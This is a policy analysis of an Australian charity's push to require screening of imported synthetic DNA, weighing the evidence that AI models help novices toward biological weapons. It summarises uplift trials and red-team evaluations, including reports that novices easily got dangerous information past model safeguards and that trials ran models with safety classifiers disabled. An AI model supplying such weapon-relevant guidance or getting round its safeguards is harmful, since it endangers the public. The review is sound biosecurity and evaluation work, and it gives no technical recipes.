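# Greg Sadler and Good Ancestors on AI-enabled biological risk in Australian biosecurity policy

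## Good Ancestors and Australia's rules on imported synthetic DNA

Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, asks the federal government to allow imports of made-to-order DNA only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. It also asks the government to test the most capable AI models, including for whether they could help someone build a biological weapon. Both requests rest on the claim that AI is reducing the skill a person needs to misuse biology. The DNA request would add a security check to import rules meant to keep exotic disease out of the country.

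### The charity and the groups around it

Greg Sadler is the chief executive of Good Ancestors, a charity that called itself Good Ancestors Policy in its earlier documents. Its description of its purpose has changed. Good Ancestors Policy's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, put reducing existential risk first, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run prospects. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on the national cyber security strategy, mentioned only improving "the long-term future of humanity" through practical policy. By May 2026 the charity was introducing itself to the Attorney-General's office as a not-for-profit focused on intergenerational fairness. The aim has probably stayed much the same, now expressed in language that better suits a minister's office.

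That last introduction comes from emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. The emails show that Good Ancestors, a small organisation, had good access to the office of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. The charity's staff met and wrote to the office from July 2025. On 20 November 2025 they sent it a risk brief on synthetic DNA, and about an hour later an adviser replied that they had followed up on the subject with the department. The charity also told the office that it was one of a handful of civil society groups worldwide to contribute to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of AI risks.

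Good Ancestors usually argues for more regulation of AI companies, but in March 2026 it favoured moving towards a copyright exemption for AI training, and told Charlton's office that this was "a slightly uncomfortable landing for us".

Much of Good Ancestors' public work goes through two coalitions. One of them, Australians for AI Safety, is a group of AI experts and others who sign joint letters and submissions. According to Good Ancestors Policy's *Safe and Responsible AI*, the charity volunteered its support when the group wrote to Ed Husic, then the responsible minister, and Sadler acted as a spokesperson. A year later, he still had roles in both the charity and the group, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, a press release of August 2024 about a Senate hearing where he gave evidence. More than 40 experts had signed the group's submission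 to that inquiry. The group's website also carried the open letter of May 2026 on DNA imports, which Sadler signed for Good Ancestors. Because Sadler speaks for both the charity and the coalition, a statement from Australians for AI Safety is weak evidence of independent support, and the names and expertise of the people who sign it are better evidence.

The other coalition, Australians for Pandemic Prevention, drew mostly on university researchers, including some at Monash, Sydney, Melbourne and Queensland. It made a joint submission to the government's inquiry into its response to COVID-19, and the charity volunteered support and expertise for that work, according to Good Ancestors Policy's *Commonwealth COVID Inquiry*. One of the coalition's eight recommendations was a framework against engineered pandemics that included screening for high-risk synthetic DNA. The charity also wanted ordinary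 people to make submissions. Good Ancestors' *Preventing the next pandemic*, the notice for a free workshop on writing them, presented the inquiry as a chance to shape the new Australian Centre for Disease Control.

### Made-to-order DNA and the screening of orders

Synthetic nucleic acids are DNA or RNA made to order. The customer sends the supplier a sequence as text, and the supplier builds the molecule and posts it. Laboratories use them to develop vaccines, improve crops and do medical research. Someone could also use them to alter or construct a pathogen, which is the reason for screening.

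Gene synthesis screening is a supplier's check of an order before it ships. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, by the US think tank IFP, explains that the order is a convenient point to check because it shows both what someone wants and who wants it. Software compares the ordered sequence with known sequences of concern, which are those that could help a pathogen or toxin cause harm. The supplier also establishes who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate purpose. It can then ship the order, refuse it, or report the customer to law enforcement.

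The condition proposed by Good Ancestors and its co-signatories in May 2026 would require a supplier to verify the customer only when the software had found a sequence of concern. Most orders would therefore go through without customer verification. A stricter scheme could vet every customer, but it would cost suppliers and researchers more.

Many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily as members of an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. According to meeting records released by the Department of Home Affairs, the agriculture department told other agencies that "traditional" DNA synthesis companies had mostly been highly compliant in screening their own orders, and that falling costs had brought new entrants into the industry. Voluntary screening can therefore cover most of the established trade and still leave a gap, the size of which depends on the new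 entrants.

The same debate is under way in the United States. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening there in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no outside company receives an order and no finished DNA crosses the border. A rule about imported DNA therefore cannot cover what the machine makes. Any check would have to apply to the machine itself, for instance to its sale or its software.

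In February 2026, Good Ancestors suggested to Charlton's office that Australia regulate synthesisers as well as require screening of imports. In the open letter three months later, it asked for a screening condition straight away, but for synthesisers it asked only for a review that would consider controls.

### What the import rules require

The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry (DAFF) runs the Biosecurity Import Conditions system (BICON), which lists the conditions on imported goods and handles import permits. The rules for genetic material come from the Biosecurity Act 2015 and a 2021 determination made under it. In *Importing nucleic acid*, a set of questions and answers for importers, DAFF explains that a synthetic copy can do the same job as material taken from an organism. The copy therefore presents the same biosecurity risk, and DAFF regulates it in the same way.

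Whether an importer needs a permit depends mainly on the organism that the sequence matches:

- For synthetic nucleic acid that matches sequences from microorganisms and infectious agents, such as viruses, the importer needs a permit.
- For synthetic material that matches sequences from multicellular organisms, the importer generally needs none. Prions and parasites are exceptions.
- For genetic material physically taken from multicellular organisms, the importer needs a permit, unless it comes from plants or fungi.
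- For DNA or RNA from healthy plants, the importer needs no permit.

A laboratory can import a synthetic copy of an ordinary mouse gene without a permit, but must apply for one to import a copy of a virus gene. Import conditions still apply to goods that need no permit.

When someone does apply, DAFF looks at what the material codes for and how the laboratory will use it. The risk can differ between a short fragment, a single gene and a whole genome. It can also differ between a diagnostic test, work in live animals and work that would produce an organism able to replicate. DAFF can restrict the end use or require the laboratory to keep the material in an approved containment facility.

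In August 2022 the department widened one of these routes, a standard permit with preset conditions for importing genetic material from disease agents. The permit had covered only nucleic acid derived directly from those agents. DAFF amended it to include synthetic nucleic acid, so long as the sequence matched a species that the permit did not exclude. The department said this expanded importers' options while keeping appropriate risk management in place. The change, which made synthetic DNA easier to import, came about fourteen months before Good Ancestors asked for screening in its New South Wales submission.

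All of this follows from the purpose of the rules, which is to keep out exotic disease. DAFF considers whether an infectious agent is foreign to Australia and whether it could reach susceptible species and start an outbreak. The danger it describes is poor management, such as a laboratory failing to contain what it has imported. In its guidance on these imports, DAFF does not discuss importers who mean harm or ask whether the overseas supplier screened the order. It does refer importers to other regimes that may apply, including the Defence Trade Controls Act and the scheme for Security Sensitive Biological Agents, which covers pathogens and toxins of security concern. The Biosecurity Act also provides for a "fit and proper person" test, which is a background check on permit applicants.

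DAFF last updated the guidance on 25 May 2023. In May 2026, the signatories of the open letter wrote that import permits still did not require DNA to come from suppliers that screen.

### Which agency does what

Four federal bodies have a part in this.

- DAFF sets import conditions and decides on permits. The power to impose conditions lies with the Director of Biosecurity, and the letter's signatories argue that using it needs no new legislation.
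- The Gene Technology Regulator oversees defined activities with genetically modified organisms, accredits organisations and certifies containment facilities. As the regulator's office told other agencies in the meeting records from Home Affairs, its Act does not regulate specific materials, actors or laboratories.
- The Australian Centre for Disease Control (Australian CDC) is the national public health agency that the government set up after COVID-19.
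- Home Affairs leads national security policy on AI and coordinates a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the National AI Plan.

The division of responsibility between Home Affairs and DAFF is awkward for a proposal of this kind. Home Affairs is responsible for security, but DAFF issues the permits, and its guidance treats synthetic DNA as a disease risk. The National AI Plan leaves each agency and regulator to deal with AI-related harms in its own field, so someone must first decide whose field this is. The letter's signatories decided it was DAFF's and wrote to the agriculture minister.

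### Where AI enters the charity's documents

By October 2023 the charity had already linked AI to the rules on imported synthetic DNA. A state cannot set federal import conditions, so in its New South Wales submission it asked the state government to press the Commonwealth for screening through the existing permit system. The next year it made the case in a federal submission, which Good Ancestors Policy summarises in *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*. Sadler (2024) addressed defence and security readers in *AI, bioterrorism and the urgent need for Australian action*, an article for *The Strategist*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website.

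AI features less in the charity's work on biosecurity itself. Good Ancestors Policy's submission to the COVID-19 inquiry mentioned AI in one supporting line. Its submission on Victoria's biosecurity strategy appears to omit AI, as the summary in *Victoria Biosecurity Strategy* describes only disease that passes from animals to people. The charity proposed surveying what farmers know about such disease, reducing contact between livestock and wildlife, and using portable tests for sick herds and flocks. Conversely, its summary of its submission to the national consultation on "safe and responsible AI" covers catastrophic risks from AI without mentioning biology.

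Over these years the charity's proposal on DNA imports barely changed, while its claim about AI grew stronger. In 2023 it wrote that AI models were "on the cusp" of being able to help someone design and release a new pathogen. In the 2026 letter, Sadler and the other signatories wrote that expertise was no longer the main constraint on making a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

| Date | Document | AI and biology |
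|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Good Ancestors Policy, national "safe and responsible AI" consultation | Catastrophic AI risk; no mention of biology in the charity's summary |
| October 2023 | Good Ancestors Policy, New South Wales AI inquiry | AI close to helping someone design and release a pathogen; call for screening of imported DNA |
| Late 2023 | Good Ancestors Policy, COVID-19 inquiry | One line: progress in biotechnology and AI may raise the risk from malicious actors |
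| Late 2023 | Australians for Pandemic Prevention, COVID-19 inquiry | AI may speed the spread of knowledge about engineering pathogens |
| Undated, for a 2024–29 strategy | Good Ancestors Policy, Victorian biosecurity strategy | Animal-to-human disease only; no mention of AI in the charity's summary |
| 2024 | Good Ancestors Policy, Senate inquiry on adopting AI | Call for DNA screening through BICON and for an institute to evaluate advanced AI |
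| Late 2024 | Sadler, article for *The Strategist* | AI could make synthetic pathogens simpler to create; call for tighter DNA import rules |
| August 2025 | Good Ancestors, cyber security strategy | AI could help less skilled people build biological and other weapons |
| May 2026 | Open letter to the agriculture minister, released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources | AI now offers expert-level guidance; call for a screening condition on import permits |

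## The argument that AI makes biological weapons easier to build

Good Ancestors argues that AI could allow more people to attempt a biological attack. Few people have known enough biology to make a weapon from synthetic DNA, but anyone can now get much of that knowledge from AI models, and a customer can order the DNA from a supplier. In the open letter of May 2026, the signatories added that a bad actor with AI guidance "still needs the materials to act", which is why they want a check on imports.

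Much of the dispute is over what "knowledge" means. People can write some of it down, such as which method to use or why an experiment failed. Researchers call the rest tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice, such as how to keep living cells free of contamination. A chatbot can clearly help with the written kind. Whether that help is enough for a beginner to finish the lab work is a question about uplift, the ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other sources, such as a search engine, would give them.

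### How the claim developed

In its submission to the COVID-19 inquiry in late 2023, Good Ancestors Policy wrote mostly about disease from animals, cleaner indoor air and planning for worse pandemics. It also argued that the next pandemic would most likely leak from a laboratory or be deliberately engineered. It wanted the Australian CDC to assess and control the risks of emerging biotechnologies, and to encourage safer practices at home and abroad. It mentioned AI only in passing. The charity based its claim about laboratories on two papers from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The biologist Kevin Esvelt wrote one and co-wrote the other, so the charity relied on a narrow set of sources for a contested judgement.

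A year later, Sadler made AI central to the case in *The Strategist*. He wrote that creating a pathogen still took a "top-notch scientist", but that experts feared AI would give tens of thousands of people the ability within a few years. He did not see materials as an obstacle, since scientists had rebuilt viruses from mail-order DNA in 2002 and 2018. He also warned of accidents, and wanted the Gene Technology Regulator to inspect the highest-containment laboratories more often than once every three years.

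Sadler described a group of tens of thousands as a future danger, but *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide already have the necessary skills and access to materials. This makes Sadler's figure less alarming. The argument depends on AI adding many people to that group, and the article gives no estimate of how many.

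Sadler offered two studies as evidence about AI, and misdescribed one of them. He wrote in the article that researchers ran a drug-discovery system in reverse, asked it for "new pathogens", and got 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in six hours. But Urbina and colleagues' *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) was about toxic chemicals like nerve agents. Unlike a poison, a pathogen multiplies in its host and can spread to others. The researchers also designed the molecules only on a computer and did not make them. The study is a real warning about chemical weapons, but screening DNA orders would not stop someone from making these chemicals. Good Ancestors Policy had cited the same paper to the COVID-19 inquiry to support its recommendation on biotechnology.

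In the other study, a chatbot suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how someone could make them from synthetic DNA. This matches a 2023 classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, including Esvelt, in which small groups of students without scientific training questioned chatbots. As Peppin and colleagues point out, no group used the internet alone, so the exercise could not measure what the chatbots added.

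### The evidence in the 2026 letter

By May 2026 the signatories had better evidence to cite. They began with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which they said confirmed that general-purpose AI could give "expert-level guidance" on developing biological and chemical weapons, including detailed laboratory instructions. In February, Good Ancestors had put it more cautiously to Charlton's office, writing that AI systems could provide detailed information relevant to such weapons. The May claim is much stronger, because expert-level guidance would partly replace an expert, while detailed information can also be found in a textbook. Good Ancestors was one of more than a dozen civil society reviewers of the report.

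The letter cites the Virology Capabilities Test, in which an AI model outperformed 94% of experts. Götting and colleagues (2025) built the test from 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question offers several statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while the best model scored about 44%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, identifies that model as OpenAI's o3.

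The 94% is therefore the model's rank among experts, and the model got more than half the questions wrong. This is still an impressive result on a hard test. In its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute also found that the best models were up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. But experts write the questions for these tests in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer.

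The letter also discusses specialised biological AI, which poses a different threat from chatbots. It cites a study in which such models generated genomes for bacteriophages not previously seen in nature. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria, so the study does not show that AI can design a virus able to infect people. Specialists also did the work in a well-equipped laboratory. The letter cites another study on protein variants that evade the human immune system, but a protein is only one component of a virus. These tools may eventually let experts make a pathogen worse than any found in nature, but these studies are weak evidence that an untrained person could make any pathogen.

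The letter cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research group, that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about eleven, had any safeguards. This figure counts every tool equally, though some predict protein shapes and others generate whole genomes. A missing safeguard matters much more in a tool that could do serious harm, so a figure covering only those tools would be more informative.

Chatbots could connect the two threats if they became able to run the specialised tools for a beginner. RAND tested seven leading AI agents on the early stages of this, including choosing the right tool for a task, and noted that such assessments were still limited.

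### A survey of 64 experts

For its AI Legislation Stress Test of August 2025, Good Ancestors asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law about five threats. One was "access to dangerous capabilities", the risk that AI makes it easier for people to conduct a cyberattack or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The experts judged how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years. Separately, they judged how severe the harm would be if it occurred. Good Ancestors set out the scale in its cyber security submission, and either the deaths or the cost could place an event at a given level:

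| Level | Deaths | Economic cost (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1–8 | Under $20 million |
| Moderate | 9–40 | $20 million–$200 million |
| Significant | 41–200 | $200 million–$2 billion |
| Severe | 201–1,000 | $2 billion–$20 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over $20 billion |

Of the experts, 84% called current government measures on access to dangerous capabilities inadequate. 33% put the chance of moderate or greater harm within five years at 55% or more. 77% rated the harm, if it happened, as "significant" or worse, including 42% who chose "catastrophic".

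That 42% describes the size of the harm, not its probability. The press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), omitted this distinction. It presented the 42% as experts estimating that the threat would kill over 1,000 Australians a year, or cost more than $20 billion, unless the government put effective regulation in place.

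Three weeks later, *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), a Strategist article on the survey, put the likelihood at 40–50%. That is compatible with the earlier figure of 33%. The survey borrowed its method from the UK's national risk assessment, and British government analysts use fixed bands of probability, in which a "realistic possibility" means roughly 40–50% and "likely or probable" starts at 55%. The 40–50% is probably the band that the median expert chose, while the 33% is the share of experts who chose a higher one. The article kept the condition on severity, and gave the expected harm as 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion a year if the threat occurred.

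Neither number is an estimate for biological weapons. A cyberattack that cost $20 million and killed nobody would count as moderate harm, and such attacks are far more common than biological ones. An expert could have been thinking of hacking when judging the likelihood and of a pandemic when judging the deaths, so combining the two answers could pair the probability of one event with the death toll of another.

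In its press release, Good Ancestors described the 64 respondents as experts from top universities, law firms and AI labs, but did not explain how it had chosen them. If it recruited through its own network, the sample would lean towards people who already shared its concern. Two contributors quoted in the press release, Alexander Saeri of MIT FutureTech and Jamie Freestone of the Australian National University, later signed the 2026 letter. The survey is reasonable evidence that informed people worry about this threat, but weaker evidence of how large the threat is.

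In another expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave "weapons & cyberattacks" more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes even after practical mitigations. This category also combines hacking with weapons, so the estimate does not isolate the risk from weapons. The experts put all 24 risks in the survey above 5%, so they may have been pessimistic about AI generally.

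### The sceptics' case

At the end of 2024, the published evidence mostly supported the sceptics. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate biological risk. Some of the authors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which gives them an interest in the question, though others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

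They found three studies that compared people using an AI model with people using only the internet. RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant difference in how well the two groups planned an attack. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't give enough detail to judge the result. A later comparison of such trials, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), lists Anthropic's as a test of 30 experts with no significant uplift. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three studies, so they were less independent than they look.

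The sceptics' deeper objection is that getting information is only an early step in a long process. An attacker also has to turn a plan into a living agent, grow it, test it and release it, and each stage needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Easier access to information might therefore barely change the chance of a successful attack. Peppin and colleagues took their account of these steps from a 2020 paper by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson. Nelson is the first signatory of the 2026 letter, so the two sides agree on what an attacker would have to do but differ over how much AI helps.

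Peppin and colleagues argued that specialised biological tools were brittle, limited by a lack of data, and hard to use well without advanced training. If so, the risk would come mainly from states and other sophisticated groups, whereas Sadler described the ability spreading to tens of thousands of people.

Small trials can miss a real effect, so a result that falls short of statistical significance does not rule out uplift. The models in those trials are also long out of date. Peppin and colleagues allowed for this, describing biological harm from AI as a future risk that it would be irresponsible to dismiss. They asked for realistic experiments that covered more of the chain, and researchers have since run several.

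### What newer trials found

Developers had changed their assessments by mid-2025. OpenAI said that GPT-5 might meaningfully help novices to create known biological or chemical threats, and Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for such risks. In November 2025, Good Ancestors told Charlton's office that the leading companies now thought their models might, without safeguards, help a novice build a biological weapon. A company can issue such a warning merely because it cannot rule the danger out.

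Some of the developers' evidence came from planning exercises. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* describes a controlled trial in which people planned 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of this kind contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test in which 57 novices worked on computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some had access to several AI models, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores. Almost 90% reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

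The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting all they could from them. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, a few participants found test questions online, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Despite these weaknesses, the effect is large, and the trial leaves little doubt that AI helps beginners with the written part of the work.

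The laboratory result was much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of the question. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a stocked laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

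Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and they got further through nearly every stage. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

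The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for routine work, but often got details wrong in tasks that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went on, while those without it became more convinced that they were missing out.

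This counts against the signatories' claim that expertise is no longer the main constraint. About 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete the core tasks, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials. However, five people in the internet-only group completed them, and more than half of that group learned to grow cells. Some of the tacit knowledge that the sceptics see as a barrier may be easier to acquire than they assume, with or without AI.

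The trial is also weak evidence that AI makes no difference. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models used in the trial date from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

The 4.16 from the computer trial and the 1.4 from the laboratory measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing such different studies directly and recommends separate estimates for different kinds of attacker. A lone beginner still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool its skills and equipment, and may do something more dangerous with the same advice. A state programme may gain less in relative terms because it is already highly capable, but even a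 small improvement could matter more there.

A more recent developer trial adds little. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial in which novices used either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, and had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. But the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and everyone used an AI model, so there was no control group against which to measure uplift. Reflection did no laboratory work for the trial, though it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

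Automation could narrow the gap between getting advice and carrying it out. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or beat experts on tasks that combined biology with software, and one OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. Such equipment would reduce the manual skill a person needs, but they would still need access to it.

Even a large measured uplift would not translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

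## The proposal to require screening of imported DNA

Screening targets the materials for a weapon rather than the knowledge needed to make one, so it could be worth having even if AI gives beginners only modest help. Since 2024, Good Ancestors has asked the federal government to require screening, but the government has not done so.

### From the Senate inquiry to the open letter

In its 2024 submission to the Senate inquiry on adopting AI, Good Ancestors Policy asked the government to update BICON to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, though the submission was mainly about setting up an AI safety institute. Sadler focused on the DNA proposal in an article in *The Strategist* that November. President Biden had ordered a screening framework, but Donald Trump had just won an election after promising to repeal the order. Sadler argued that other countries should adopt equivalent requirements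 to preserve the norm of screening, and called matching the US approach "a no-brainer".

The article overstated what the US required. Sadler wrote that all DNA manufacturers now had to screen orders going to the US and know their customers. But the duty was a condition of federal research funding, according to the US government's page on the policy, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers who took federal life sciences money had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from suppliers that screened, but a supplier could still sell unscreened DNA to a privately funded customer. If Australia had copied this rule, it would have bound grant recipients but not other importers, which is less than Sadler wanted.

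Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) show that the charity then took the proposal to Andrew Charlton's office. In July 2025 the charity's staff pointed out that Trump's AI Action Plan backed enforced screening, and suggested that Australia could support a policy of "accelerating safety rather than blocking AI progress". On 20 November, while the government was preparing its National AI Plan, they proposed a sentence for the plan announcing that BICON now required screening of all imported synthetic DNA, "making us a world leader". They thought this would be "very achievable and free".

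The plan came out in December without that announcement. Its discussion of synthetic biology refers to the group of agencies that Home Affairs coordinates. In February 2026 the charity told Charlton's office that it was excited to see this in the plan and wanted it turned into "concrete action".

The open letter to Julie Collins, the agriculture minister, followed on 4 May. The charity coordinated it and sent copies to the Prime Minister and other ministers. More than 125 people signed, including biosecurity specialists, the federal MP Kate Chaney, an Anthropic employee and many members of the public who listed no relevant expertise.

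### The three recommendations

The signatories asked Collins's department to do three things:

1. Add a screening condition to every BICON permit for synthetic nucleic acids. The importer would have to use a supplier that screens orders and that verifies the customer when it finds a sequence of concern. There should also be a way to confirm that suppliers comply.
2. Give priority to applicants for higher-risk permits when applying the "fit and proper person" test, the background check in the Biosecurity Act, and publish criteria for its use.
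3. Review the whole regime with other agencies, industry, academia and civil society. The review would cover DNA made in Australia, benchtop synthesisers and ways to check suppliers.

The signatories argue that the Biosecurity Act 2015 already allows the condition. Australia has committed to keeping biosecurity risk very low, and they say the science now gives officers reasonable grounds to find unscreened synthetic DNA an unacceptable risk. They also cite the responsibility the National AI Plan gives regulators.

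There is little doubt that DAFF can set permit conditions, since it already uses them to restrict how laboratories use and store genetic material. It is less clear whether the Act is meant to manage risks from a customer's intentions or a foreign company's screening practices. DAFF's current guidance addresses poor handling, but a pathogen released on purpose also spreads disease, so the department could plausibly accept the wider reading of the Act. However, the letter does not name a section of the Act that would support the condition or cite any legal advice.

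The recommendation is also narrower than the sentence the charity drafted in November, which covered all imported synthetic DNA. A condition on permits would cover only material that needs a permit, and synthetic copies of animal and plant genes generally don't need one. The condition would therefore exempt most routine orders and apply mainly to viruses and other microorganisms. To cover the exempt orders too, DAFF would have to add a screening requirement to the import conditions for goods that need no permit.

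### One order under both sets of rules

Suppose a university laboratory in Brisbane wants a single gene from an animal virus to develop a diagnostic test, and finds an overseas company that will make the gene.

| Stage | Present rules | With the letter's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | The laboratory tells DAFF what the gene codes for and how it will use it | The same |
| Background check | DAFF can apply the fit and proper person test | DAFF gives priority to higher-risk applicants, using published criteria |
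| Choice of supplier | The laboratory can use any supplier | The laboratory must use one that screens |
| Check of the sequence | The supplier decides whether to do one | The supplier compares the gene with known sequences of concern |
| Check of the customer | The supplier decides whether to do one | The supplier verifies the laboratory if the gene is a sequence of concern |
| Check of the supplier | None | Someone confirms that the supplier screens; the letter leaves open who and how |
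| Use in the laboratory | DAFF can limit the use and require containment | The same |

Very little would change for this laboratory. If it already buys from one of the large companies that screen voluntarily, it might notice nothing. DAFF already knows who the laboratory is and what it wants. The condition would add a second check by a company that sees the exact sequence ordered and can compare it with known threats. This could catch an order that differs from what the laboratory told DAFF, or an employee who misuses the laboratory's permit.

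The condition would do much less to stop someone who imports DNA without a permit, which already breaks the import rules. The permit system does not require overseas suppliers to ask whether Australian customers have permits, so that leaves border officers to find the parcel. The proposal could still affect this person indirectly if suppliers start screening everyone to keep their permit-holding Australian customers. DAFF could go further by accepting only suppliers that ask for a permit before shipping to Australia, but the signatories did not propose this.

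The proposal's main weakness is that the people most likely to obey the condition are those who already deal openly with DAFF. Most of the proposal's security value therefore depends on changing how suppliers behave.

### The government's position

Officials have been more cautious than the charity. Heavily redacted meeting records released by the Department of Home Affairs show that agencies supported an approach they called "Protect and Promote", which meant managing the risks of synthetic biology without overregulating an industry that earns Australia significant revenue. They thought current regulations offered "a certain level of protection for now" but might need fine-tuning, and they agreed to watch for developments that might require more regulation.

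According to a later record, dated 30 January 2026, DAFF raised education as an alternative to more burdensome regulation and cited the US and the EU as places that prioritised education. Home Affairs noted that the US was encouraging like-minded countries to consider screening frameworks, with different levels of compulsion. Members also said that companies wanted information about risks but might avoid talking to government if they expected regulation to follow.

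Education could help a start-up that doesn't know its obligations, but it would do less to stop a supplier from skipping screening to save money. DAFF itself had told the meeting that falling costs were bringing new companies into the trade. The foreign examples are also out of date, since the US has now adopted binding rules for the research it funds and the European Commission has proposed mandatory ones.

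These are notes of discussions between officials, and the redactions may hide firmer views. The notes show that the agencies knew about the gap in supplier screening before the open letter arrived. As of early December 2026, no reply from Collins or change to the permit conditions appears to be public. The released emails come from a different minister's office, so they might not include any reply Collins sent.

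### Rules in other countries

The signatories told Collins that the US, New Zealand, the EU and the UK were each "taking steps" on screening. This was accurate, but none of the four had a rule in force that covered every supplier.

| Place | Position | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and the suppliers that want to sell to them |
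| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with a screening provision | Nobody yet under the proposal |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024; ministers considering legislation | Nobody |
| New Zealand | Bill introduced with screening requirements | Nobody yet under the bill |

Sadler had feared that Trump would end screening in the US. Trump did revoke Biden's order, but the policy that eventually replaced the 2024 framework is stricter. NTI, a US security organisation, describes the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.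 Benchtop synthesisers may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Bipartisan bills in both chambers of Congress could extend screening to them. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that one of these bills would apply to every supplier that sells to US customers and set up audits.

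Biosecurity specialists broadly welcomed the policy but doubted parts of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it covers only new benchtop machines, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace machines already in laboratories, but the policy does not require this. Gronvall also called screening only one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Drew Endy of Stanford University was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do its part.

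The UK has moved more slowly. The UK government said in a policy paper that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk", much milder language than the Australian letter used. By July 2026 it had surveyed how many suppliers and users followed its guidance. It planned to decide over the next year whether to make screening a legal duty, according to its progress report on the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). A month later, ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons that could include such a duty, The Star reported in *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

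### Whether voluntary screening is enough

Voluntary screening covers a large part of the market. An older report, IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, put the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium at roughly 80% of the industry. This is consistent with the estimate in Sadler's article that about 20% of manufactured DNA was not screened.

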